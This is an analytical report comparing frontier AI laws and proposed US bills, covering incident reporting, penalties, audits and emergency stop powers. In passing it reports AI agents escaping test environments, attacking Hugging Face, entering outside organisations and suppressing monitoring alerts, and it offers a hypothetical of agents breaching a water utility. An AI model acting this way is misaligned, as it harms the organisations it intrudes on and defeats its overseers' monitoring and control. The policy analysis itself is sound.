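Relying on nonprofits creates a different problem, because there are so few of them. METR is working inside Anthropic, has agreed to examine OpenAI's models and helped document the Hugging Face incident. It is also investigating Anthropic's own incidents, and UK AISI wants it to review the July test. METR's blind spots could therefore affect most of the independent checks on the industry. Government testers could reduce that dependence, but Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, told the Associated Press that their role is unclear if the largest labs are also hiring their own evaluators.

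None of the published terms allows an evaluator to halt a training run or block a release. A lab that dislikes a report can decline to renew the arrangement. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks and Apollo's four months, so OpenAI will soon have to decide whether to renew them.

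## The laws that already bind frontier developers

The European Union, China and California already have laws in force for developers of powerful models, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. These laws apply whether or not a company agrees to them, whereas an evaluator who works inside a lab by invitation has only the rights the lab agreed to.

These laws impose two kinds of duty. The first requires a lab to publish its safety policy and follow it. If that policy allows the lab to release any model its own risk committee considers safe enough, the lab breaks the law by skipping the committee or lying about what it found, but not by having a committee with low standards. The second requires the lab to meet a standard that somebody else sets, so an agency or a court can decide that the committee was wrong. The American state laws impose almost exclusively the first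 kind, while the European and Chinese laws contain some of the second.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's strictest rules for model developers cover "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable models that could significantly affect the EU market, public health, safety or fundamental rights, and could spread widely. The Act presumes that a model trained on more than 10^25 FLOP poses such a risk. According to Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, a developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold. This applies to any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever it is based.

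Article 55 then imposes four duties. The developer must:

1. evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses;
2. assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from developing, selling or using it;
3. keep track of serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay";
4. ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

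The European Commission's *Recital 114* adds that evaluation should happen particularly before the model first goes on the market, and that mitigation should be continuous. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

The Act gives little detail, so independent experts wrote a Code of Practice, which the EU published in July 2025. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among its signatories. Meta announced that month that it would not sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but Article 55 is binding whether or not a company signs. Signatories can point to the Code to show that they comply. A company that follows neither an approved code nor a European harmonised standard must demonstrate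 "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

The safety chapter fills in some of what the Act leaves open. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, signatories must protect a model against theft and unauthorised release throughout its life, and must deal with insider risks. The chapter gives them two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. However, the Code has each company define and justify its own criteria for acceptable risk, and commits the company not to go ahead unless the risk meets them.

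A company that breaks these rules faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% figure is higher for any company with a turnover above €500 million.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) gives the law's definition of a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, which makes it harder to avoid the law by moving compute to the later stages of training. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose combined revenue with their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

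A large developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework that covers ten topics, including its thresholds for dangerous abilities, the security of unreleased weights, the use of outside assessors, and the risk that a model evades oversight during internal use. It must also publish a report with each new model that summarises its risk assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the state a confidential summary of the risks from internal use.

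SB 53 therefore makes a lab's own promises binding for as long as the lab keeps them in its policy. When Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause in February 2026, the law had been in effect for eight weeks, and it required the company only to publish the new policy within 30 days and justify the change. The law also gives a lab's lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording, since "we will stop" is much easier to break than "we may consider stopping".

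#### Incidents that need not be reported

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if someone's life is in immediate danger. The definition of such an incident is narrow. It covers:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to model weights, if death or bodily injury results;
- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or bodily injury;
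- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident;
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so it would have been reportable only under the fourth heading. Escaping from a test environment is not clearly the same as deceiving the developer, so on this reading California's law did not clearly require a report of the best-known AI incident of the year. The Medicare breach fits the heading even less well. OpenAI disclosed in October that agents had suppressed monitoring alerts, which fits better, though someone would still have to show that this materially increased the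 risk of catastrophe.

According to an analysis by the California Legislature, lawmakers narrowed the definition while the bill was passing by limiting some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The California State Assembly records that, to address opponents' concerns, they dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million.

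Two details weaken the law further. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer has to report incidents but faces no fine under SB 53 if it does not. The whistleblower section protects staff responsible for handling safety risks when they report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but not when they report to outside evaluators. It might therefore give little help to the OpenAI employees who believe the company dismissed them over their contacts with evaluators, even if they are right.

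Two other Californian bills, in the versions legislators debated in 2025, dealt with the people who would check the labs and set no safety standards for models. SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify developers, and certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and meet rules on independence.

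### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act began as a tougher law, but amendments in March 2026 brought it close to California's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same compute and revenue thresholds and nearly the same list of ten topics. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, whereas California requires only a description of their approach. They must also report a critical incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has happened, a shorter deadline than California's. The act uses California's definition of an incident, so it would not have required a report about Hugging Face either.

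New York's law also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to administer it. Large developers must file a statement naming their main owners, renew it every two years and share the office's costs. The office can write rules to implement the law and consider further reporting requirements, so developers' duties could grow without a new statute. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the original limits were $10 million and $30 million.

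Illinois's SB 315 passed the state senate 52 to 5 and the house 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, and the governor signed it on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as following the same core template as the other two laws, with New York's 72-hour deadline and penalties. It goes significantly further by requiring an annual audit by an independent third party, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

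The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to file an ownership statement from 1 January 2027, and to have a framework and hire an auditor from 1 January 2028. The auditor must have experience with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the result. The White House accord of September 2026 left out these details. The rule on financial interests might also exclude an auditor that has a joint business with the lab, as Accenture has with Anthropic, although the act does not define a financial interest.

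The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied" with one section of the act, describe any important departures from it, and assess the company's internal controls in detail. That section includes the duty to follow the framework, so the auditor would catch a lab that promised a test and skipped it. It does not cover incident reporting, which is in another section, or require the auditor to judge whether the promised test was any good. The company must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days, and state officials who ask for the report are also entitled only to a redacted version.

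### China's filing system

China regulates at a different stage, before a service launches to the public. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which almost always includes a chatbot for the general public, needs a security assessment and an algorithm filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Although this is formally a filing duty, in practice officials review the service before launch, so it works much like pre-release approval.

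The assessment has numerical pass marks. Under a technical document of February 2024, since turned into a national standard, the developer must draw at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Among the laws here, this is the clearest case of a standard written by someone other than the developer.

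The thresholds mostly measure the content of answers. The list of unacceptable content includes threats to state power and to "core socialist values", alongside discrimination, commercial violations and breaches of privacy. A model could pass with a high score and still be able to break into a hospital's network. The measures also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so they do not cover internal deployment, where most of the 2026 incidents in American labs began.

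### Conditions on one company

State officials have also imposed duties on one lab, OpenAI. It started as a charity, and the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise charities. OpenAI could turn its business arm into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public mission) only if neither objected. Both allowed the change in October 2025, on conditions.

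Under the conditions that Delaware announced, the new company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission on safety and security questions and must ignore shareholders' financial interests. The non-profit board's safety committee can order the company to take protective measures, up to halting the release of a model that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board but can attend all of that board's meetings. The non-profit alone appoints the company's directors, and the state gets advance notice of significant changes to the company's governance.

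This committee had the legal power to stop the launch of GPT-6 Astra, a power no outside tester had. But the committee is part of OpenAI's non-profit, so although the conditions specify who decides and what they may consider, OpenAI's non-profit still sets the standard. The approach is also hard to repeat. The two states had leverage because OpenAI needed permission to restructure, and a lab that was a for-profit company from the start would have no reason to ask for it.

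### The rules side by side

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | China's Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Models presumed risky above 10^25 FLOP | Developers above 10^26 FLOP; most duties need revenue above $500 million | Same as California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same as California | Public generative AI services that could influence opinion |
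| **Main duty** | Evaluate, mitigate systemic risk, secure the model adequately | Publish and follow own framework | Publish and follow own framework; file ownership statement | Same as New York, plus annual audit | Pass security assessment and file before launch |
| **Incident reports** | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at risk | 72 hours; 24 if life is at risk | 72 hours; 24 if life is at risk | Promptly, for illegal content |
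| **Enforcer** | The Commission's AI Office | Attorney General | Attorney general; financial regulator for filings | Attorney General; emergency agency for filings | Cyberspace Administration and other ministries |
| **Maximum penalty** | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Set by other laws; can include suspending the service |
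| **Start** | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 | August 2023 |

The three state laws are much more like one another than like the EU's. Maldonado thinks they share a weakness in the 10^26 threshold, which no model had crossed when the Biden administration first chose it. She cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will exceed it by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The revenue test reduces this problem because small companies that cross the threshold take on only light duties, but the laws will increasingly cover large companies' less dangerous models too.

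### Whether any law requires adequate safety

ARI's claim that no law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate holds for the state laws. All three require a framework that describes how the developer reviews "adequacy of mitigations" before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company. A lab must therefore write about adequacy, but no clause makes it liable for weak protections if it described them honestly and applied them. Illinois's audits do not change this. California's legislators wrote in the preamble that safety will "depend in part" on developers taking due care, but they did not make due care a duty.

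Article 55 of the EU Act fits ARI's claim less well. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, a copy of the text, labs must ensure an "adequate level" of cybersecurity protection, which is very nearly the word ARI says is missing. A lab that guarded its weights badly would break EU law even if it had published a bad security plan and followed it. Labs must also "assess and mitigate" other systemic risks. The text does not specify how far, but a token measure would hardly count as mitigation, and the Commission can demand more if its own evaluation raises serious and substantiated concerns.

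ARI could reply that the Code lets each signatory define the level of risk it will accept, so in practice much of the standard still comes from the company. It could also reply that nobody yet knows what "adequate" means, because the EU has no harmonised standard for these models and no court has ruled on the article. Both points are fair, but they concern how demanding the EU's duty will be. Many laws begin with a general word such as "reasonable" or "adequate" that regulators and judges define over years of cases, and a company can breach a general duty before anyone has fully defined it.

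China's measures also require developers to meet an outside standard, but mainly for the content of answers, and ARI was writing about catastrophic risk. ARI's claim is therefore correct for American law, and for China on catastrophic risk, but too strong for the EU. An American developer that sells its models in Europe already has a legal duty to provide adequate cybersecurity and a looser duty for other serious risks.

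### What regulators have done so far

The Commission gained enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, describes powers to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office first used its powers on 29 August, by sending two sets of formal information requests. One went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. The other concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, and the Commission did not name the recipients.

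In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies asked about safety. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office had found the two companies' voluntary documents insufficient. The requests cover the attack on Hugging Face and the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered. They are legally binding, and a company can be fined solely for giving incomplete or misleading information.

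The Commission had not yet opened a formal investigation when several headlines said it had. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, citing Bloomberg, quotes a Commission spokesperson who said the Commission had "only sent information requests" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's anonymous sources expect formal investigations to open in December, or possibly January. Newsit adds that an investigation could increase tensions with Washington, since President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

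#### The dispute over tests

A formal case would depend on whether the Act applies to a model that a company is still testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was never meant for release. Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers contest the Act's reach. A Commission official told Punto Informatico (*Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*) that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market.

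Article 55 gives the Commission some support because it expressly covers risks that stem from "the development" of a model. The companies' best reply is that the duty falls on the provider of a model on the market, and a prototype that nobody can buy has no such provider. On that view, "development" covers only the making of models that later go on sale. The Commission's position also has a problem, because if the rules begin only when a model escapes, the duty to prevent the escape would apply only after it had happened. Bloomberg's sources suggest avoiding this by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

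A smaller problem is timing. The duties had applied for nearly a year when the agents attacked Hugging Face, but the Commission could not enforce them until three weeks later.

#### The states

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is suing OpenAI under general business law for $2,500 per violation, although SB 53 allows up to $1 million. That suggests SB 53 fitted the facts badly, which is consistent with its narrow definition of an incident. He may also have chosen general business law because SB 53's enforcement clause provides only for monetary penalties, and he wants a court to change how OpenAI works as well. He could still use SB 53 if he found that OpenAI had broken its own published framework, for example by leaving some tests unmonitored after promising to monitor them all. New York's and Illinois's laws have not taken effect, so they have no enforcement record.

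The public will learn fairly little from California's incident reports. The law exempts them from public records requests, and the state's first annual summary, due from 1 January 2027, must be anonymised and aggregated. There are so few large developers that it may be hard to write an honest summary without identifying one of them.

### What a fine is worth to a lab

Whether these penalties deter a lab depends on how they compare with what it gains by breaking the rule. A fine of 3% of annual turnover equals about 11 days of revenue, or $1.41 billion for a lab with revenue of $47 billion a year. For the same lab, a $1 million penalty equals about 11 minutes of revenue, and New York's and Illinois's $3 million penalty for a repeated violation equals about 34 minutes.

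A lab also has to be caught. If p is the chance that a regulator discovers a violation and imposes a fine F, the expected cost is p × F, and breaking the rule pays whenever the gain is larger than that. Suppose the lab skips a required assessment and releases a new model a week early, and that the model raises its revenue by 5%. The extra week is worth:

$47 billion × 0.05 × 7/365 ≈ $45 million

| Penalty | Maximum | Expected cost if p = 10% | Expected cost if p = 50% | Chance of a fine needed to offset $45 million |
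|---|---|---|---|---|
| California; first violation in New York or Illinois | $1 million | $0.1 million | $0.5 million | Not possible, even at 100% |
| Later violation in New York or Illinois | $3 million | $0.3 million | $1.5 million | Not possible, even at 100% |
| EU | $1.41 billion | $141 million | $705 million | About 3% |

The 5% is hypothetical, but a model that raised revenue by only 0.11% would still earn back a $1 million penalty in one week. Even the $30 million that New York's legislators first wrote into their law for repeat violations would not have offset the gain in this example. A state could count each missing document or false statement as a separate violation, but at New York's rates it would take 16 violations to exceed $45 million, or 31 if the lab had an even chance of escaping a fine.

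The EU's result depends much more on the assumptions. The Commission may well impose far less than the maximum, and a fine a tenth as large would need a 32% chance of being imposed to deter the same lab. If being first were worth a week's revenue, about $900 million, even the maximum fine would need a 64% chance. The Act also bases the fine on the previous financial year's revenue, so the fine deters companies less the faster they grow. If a lab's revenue doubles every year, the maximum is about five and a half days of its current revenue.

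Violations can have consequences beyond fines. If a lab lies in a document required by SB 53, private plaintiffs and other regulators can quote the false statement against it, and Illinois's audit reports will be public in redacted form. These effects are hard to quantify, but they probably matter more than the state fines.

The EU's largest threat is the Commission's power to make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, rather than its power to fine. If a fifth of the lab's revenue came from Europe and depended on that model, each week off the market would cost it about $180 million, four times what it gained by releasing a week early. In cash.ch's report *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, Virkkunen argues that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. The Commission has not yet ordered any frontier lab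 to take a model off the market.

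## Proposals for approval, audit and stop powers

No US law lets an official find a frontier lab's safety practices inadequate, or stop a model under a published standard. Several proposals in Congress would change that, ranging from mandatory incident reports to a ban on superintelligence. Most are still drafts, outlines or bills waiting in committee.

The November 2026 elections improved these proposals' chances. From January, Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. One exit poll, cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), found that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But most Senate bills need 60 votes, so Democrats would have to win over four Republicans. If President Trump vetoed a bill and every member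 voted, overriding him would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Bills that don't pass by early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

### Compulsory reports and audits

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is the most detailed of these proposals. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier carries the duties of those below it.

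| Tier | Who is in it | Duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; register its owners; report the risks of internal use, normally every three months |
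| Very large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over 36 months | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its safeguards are adequate |

A lab must meet both a revenue and a spending threshold to fall in the upper tiers, which leaves a gap. A lab that spent $5 billion on a model for its own use and sold nothing would not count as large, so it would need no safety framework or auditor, though it would still have to report incidents.

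The definition of an incident is much wider than California's. Loss of control of a model counts even if nobody is hurt, and so does unauthorised access to its weights. OpenAI would very probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack, which SB 53 did not clearly require. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, or alert law enforcement within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger.

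Each day of delay counts as a separate violation, with a fine of up to $1 million. OpenAI learned of the Medicare breach sometime in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. A developer that reported to US officials on the same schedule would have missed its deadline by 7 to 37 days and faced a maximum fine of $7 million to $37 million. However, the developer would report to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, and the bill does not require it to tell the victim, so Services Australia could still have been told late.

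Trahan's CLAIM Act, a separate discussion draft, would help victims more directly by letting them sue a developer whose AI system harms them through conduct that would be unlawful for a person. The National Law Review doubts that Trump would sign such a law. It reports that, in the meantime, Democratic committee leaders in the House have asked five frontier companies to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them. That deadline is shorter than the bill's, but compliance is voluntary.

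### Safety standards from outside the lab

The annual audit would check whether a large developer followed its own framework, much as Illinois will require. The licensed verifier, called an independent verification organisation (IVO), would judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. The IVO would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and would report to the company and the under secretary at the same time, at least every six months.

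Under the bill, a model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A hypothetical model that would bring $20 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $500 billion disaster would pass easily, because its expected loss is 0.01 × $500 billion = $5 billion. A regulator that set a maximum acceptable probability of disaster might well reject the same model. The bill also does not specify who must receive the benefits, so a company's customers could gain while other people bear the risk.

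A poor assessment from the verifier would not automatically bring a penalty. The developer has 14 days to describe what it will do about the verifier's recommendations, and the verifier then gives an opinion on whether that is enough. The listed penalties cover refusing access, failing to respond or misleading the government, but not having weak safeguards. The under secretary could close much of this gap through the regulations the bill requires on when corrective action becomes mandatory and on the minimum content of frameworks.

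If a model caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the verifiers that had assessed it only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. This protection might persuade cautious firms to become verifiers, but the main penalty for careless work would be the loss of a licence.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has set out six principles for regulating AI but has not yet turned them into a bill. The National Law Review reports that they call for enforceable safety standards written by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), independent audits before release, and mandatory incident reports. Crowell & Moring adds that the incidents would include dangerous cyber capabilities and unsafe recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors.

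ARI's blueprint goes further by having federal examiners test models and inspect each lab continuously, as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. Private verifiers could take on some compliance checks once enough of them were qualified, but the government would always judge adequacy itself. Safety margins could never fall below the level set in an earlier cycle. This rule is a response to labs rewriting their own frameworks, but it would also make an overcautious standard hard to undo.

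### Emergency orders

The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models showed that officials will stop a model if they are worried enough, even without a law designed for the purpose. Three proposals would replace that improvised power with a defined one.

The three proposals are the FRONTIER Act, ARI's blueprint and a bill written by Anthropic. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes Anthropic's bill as a private draft that the company has shared with members of Congress. The draft is based on a framework Anthropic published in June.

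| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | ARI's blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who stops the model** | The commerce secretary | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | Senior officials named in the statute |
| **On what grounds** | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | A foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escaped model | Present or imminent severe harm |
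| **When a court steps in** | After a final order, which can come up to 45 days after the first one | Before the model stops | Officials must ask a court to extend the order within 72 hours, or it lapses |

The proposed FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. Read literally, the definition of "imminent" covers a risk that exists today even if the harm itself could be years away. A court might read it more narrowly, but the sponsors could remove the doubt by requiring the harm to be near, as Anthropic's draft does.

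The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu of California plans to push in the new Congress, is meant to ensure that companies can carry out an order to stop a system. Crowell & Moring explain that covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down, and that the homeland security secretary could order a shutdown when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents. OpenAI's training run of 20 September, which continued for two hours after an agent escaped, is a good argument for requiring that ability. The secretary could order a shutdown only after serious harm, whereas the FRONTIER Act allows officials to act beforehand.

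### One release under the FRONTIER Act

Suppose the FRONTIER Act has been in force for several years, and the company in Texas that trained a model with 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP belongs to the top tier and has already hired a verifier. On day 0, it puts the model on sale without needing anyone's permission and publishes a report on the model's intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments.

On day 20 the developer's engineers discover that agents running an updated version of the model have left a test environment and entered the control systems of a company that treats drinking water, though the agents have changed nothing there. The developer stops the test, but the verifier concludes that the model could do it again and that an attack on a water plant could injure hundreds of people.

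| Day | What happens | Rule in the bill |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | The developer learns that it lost control of the agents | The 72-hour clock starts |
| 23 | Its report to the under secretary is due | Up to $1 million for each day it is late |
| 24 | The verifier decides that the risk is catastrophic and imminent | It must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours |
| 27 | The secretary has the verifier's referral | The secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem |
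| 30 | The secretary serves a provisional order | It takes effect at once |
| 40 | Last day to ask for a hearing | 10 days after service |
| 70 | Last day for the secretary's decision, if the request came on day 40 | 30 days after the request |
| 72 | The secretary issues a final order with written findings | The provisional order must still be in force |
| 162 | The final order lapses | 90 days, renewable on fresh findings |

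The order could restrict only some uses of the model. For example, the secretary could forbid the developer to run agents with internet access but let it keep serving ordinary customers. Unless the order provided otherwise, it would also cover fine-tuned versions of the model and any later model trained largely on its outputs, so the developer could not avoid the order by renaming the model.

The order on day 30 would have to state its basis, the conditions for lifting it and any repair that would remove the danger. At the hearing, the secretary would have to show adequate evidence. If the developer fixed the problem on day 45 and applied for release, it would get an answer by day 59. Anthropic had none of these guarantees in June.

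But no court could review the provisional order until the final one arrived on day 72, except on constitutional grounds. By then the developer would have been under compulsory restriction for 42 days, compared with 18 days for the entire June episode. A secretary who let a provisional order lapse might never have to defend it in court. A developer could shorten the wait by requesting a hearing on the day it received the order. If no final order followed, the provisional one would then lapse by day 67 instead of day 75. ARI's version protects companies better here because the government has to go to court within three days.

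Defying an order would carry a fine of up to $10 million a day. The maximum fine would exceed the roughly $6.4 million a day earned by the model in the earlier example, which added 5% to a lab's $47 billion annual revenue. But a model that brought in half of the lab's revenue would earn about $64 million a day, more than the fine. In that case the deterrent would be prison, since a wilful violation carries a sentence of up to ten years.

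If the same agents had entered a company that hosts datasets, as OpenAI's did in July, the developer would have had to report it, but the secretary would have struggled to show a risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Many serious incidents would therefore be reported and fixed without any order.

The FRONTIER Act would also require federal officials, including the president, to use its procedure whenever they restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would not necessarily prevent a repeat of the June letter, because Commerce cited the danger of foreign military-intelligence use and could argue that export law still covers that.

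### Testing before release, and a licence to release

A stop order comes after a developer has acted, whereas a pre-release rule would require the developer to provide evidence first. How strict the rule is depends on who tests the model and what happens if it fails.

Under Anthropic's draft, developers would test their own models for serious risks and publish the results, and outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review both the developer and its models. Cantwell's independent audits would come earlier, before release. The bill that follows will determine whether a model that failed its audit could still go on sale.

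A government test can also be compulsory without being a veto. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a plan in which CAISI would have to evaluate each model before release. CAISI could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The paper objects that such a gate "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". Suppose CAISI had three teams, each needing the full period to test one model. If five labs each submitted a model at once, two models would reach the market untested. A developer might even have a reason to release when the testers were busiest.

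The alternative is a true licence, under which a company cannot release a model until the agency approves it, however long that takes. That would remove the incentive to wait for a review deadline to pass, but an understaffed agency could then hold up harmless products for months. The National Law Review notes that Democrats disagree about licensing, and that one proposal would give AI companies a federal charter like a bank's. A charter would authorise the company rather than each release.

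### A ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in both houses in September 2026. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress sets up a federal agency to protect the public from AI.

The ban's scope depends on the definition, whose criteria include the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured systems without authorisation, and to keep running when a person tries to switch the system off. If a system had to meet every criterion, the ban might cover nothing that exists. If any one were enough, it could cover models already on sale, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents have both entered outside systems without permission. A ban on release would also not prevent what its supporters fear most, a superintelligence escaping from a laboratory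 before release. The pause on development addresses that risk, which makes it the more important half of the bill.

Sanders told the Senate in December that AI development should count as a national emergency. Representative Ro Khanna, a co-sponsor, plans a related bill that would forbid models capable of recursive self-improvement until other safeguards are in place. It would also set criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorised systems. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan has proposed a similar ban. These proposals are the furthest from becoming law, since they would need Republican votes to pass the Senate and to override a veto.

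### What the labs would accept

ARI counts Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the developers that have published blueprints for federal legislation. Anthropic has also drafted a bill. According to Baker Botts' summary, the company would accept requirements to test its models, publish safety plans and reports, protect whistleblowers, report major incidents to the Commerce Department and undergo regular outside review. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. The underlying framework targets developers of very large models with annual AI revenue above $500 million or annual AI research spending above $1 billion. It would therefore include a lab with huge spending and no sales, which the FRONTIER Act leaves in its bottom tier.

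Baker Botts lists no government-written safety standard and no approval before release among the proposal's terms. The power to stop a model covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but apparently not chemical or nuclear weapons. Among federal agencies, only Commerce would keep the power to suspend a model, and it would have to persuade a judge first. The request is understandable from a company that lost two products overnight in June, and it also serves the company's interests.

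Baker Botts observes that none of the incidents labs have disclosed caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. This suggests that officials would rarely use the stop power, but not that it would have been useless, because the draft lets them act on the risk of such harm even if none has happened.

OpenAI's most specific requests, to California and Australia, are for monitoring during training and compulsory incident reports. These measures would require rivals to do what OpenAI says it already does, but would not give officials the power to stop a model. According to the newsletter AI Central, OpenAI has reversed its opposition to Californian safety bills. Google has joined the September accord and CAISI's testing programme, both voluntary.

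The three companies come closest to agreement on disclosure. Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, says both large developers and safety advocates already support disclosure, transparency and third-party audits (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). An outside standard of adequacy would take more control away from the labs than disclosure would, and Anthropic's draft seems to leave it out.

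### Objections and replies

#### Who pays for compliance

AI Central argues that the labs' campaign for regulation is regulatory capture. The leading companies already have safety teams, outside evaluators and board committees, so a law modelled on the September accord would cost them little. Smaller companies and developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, would have to set these up from scratch. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has likewise called the campaign a moat against competitors.

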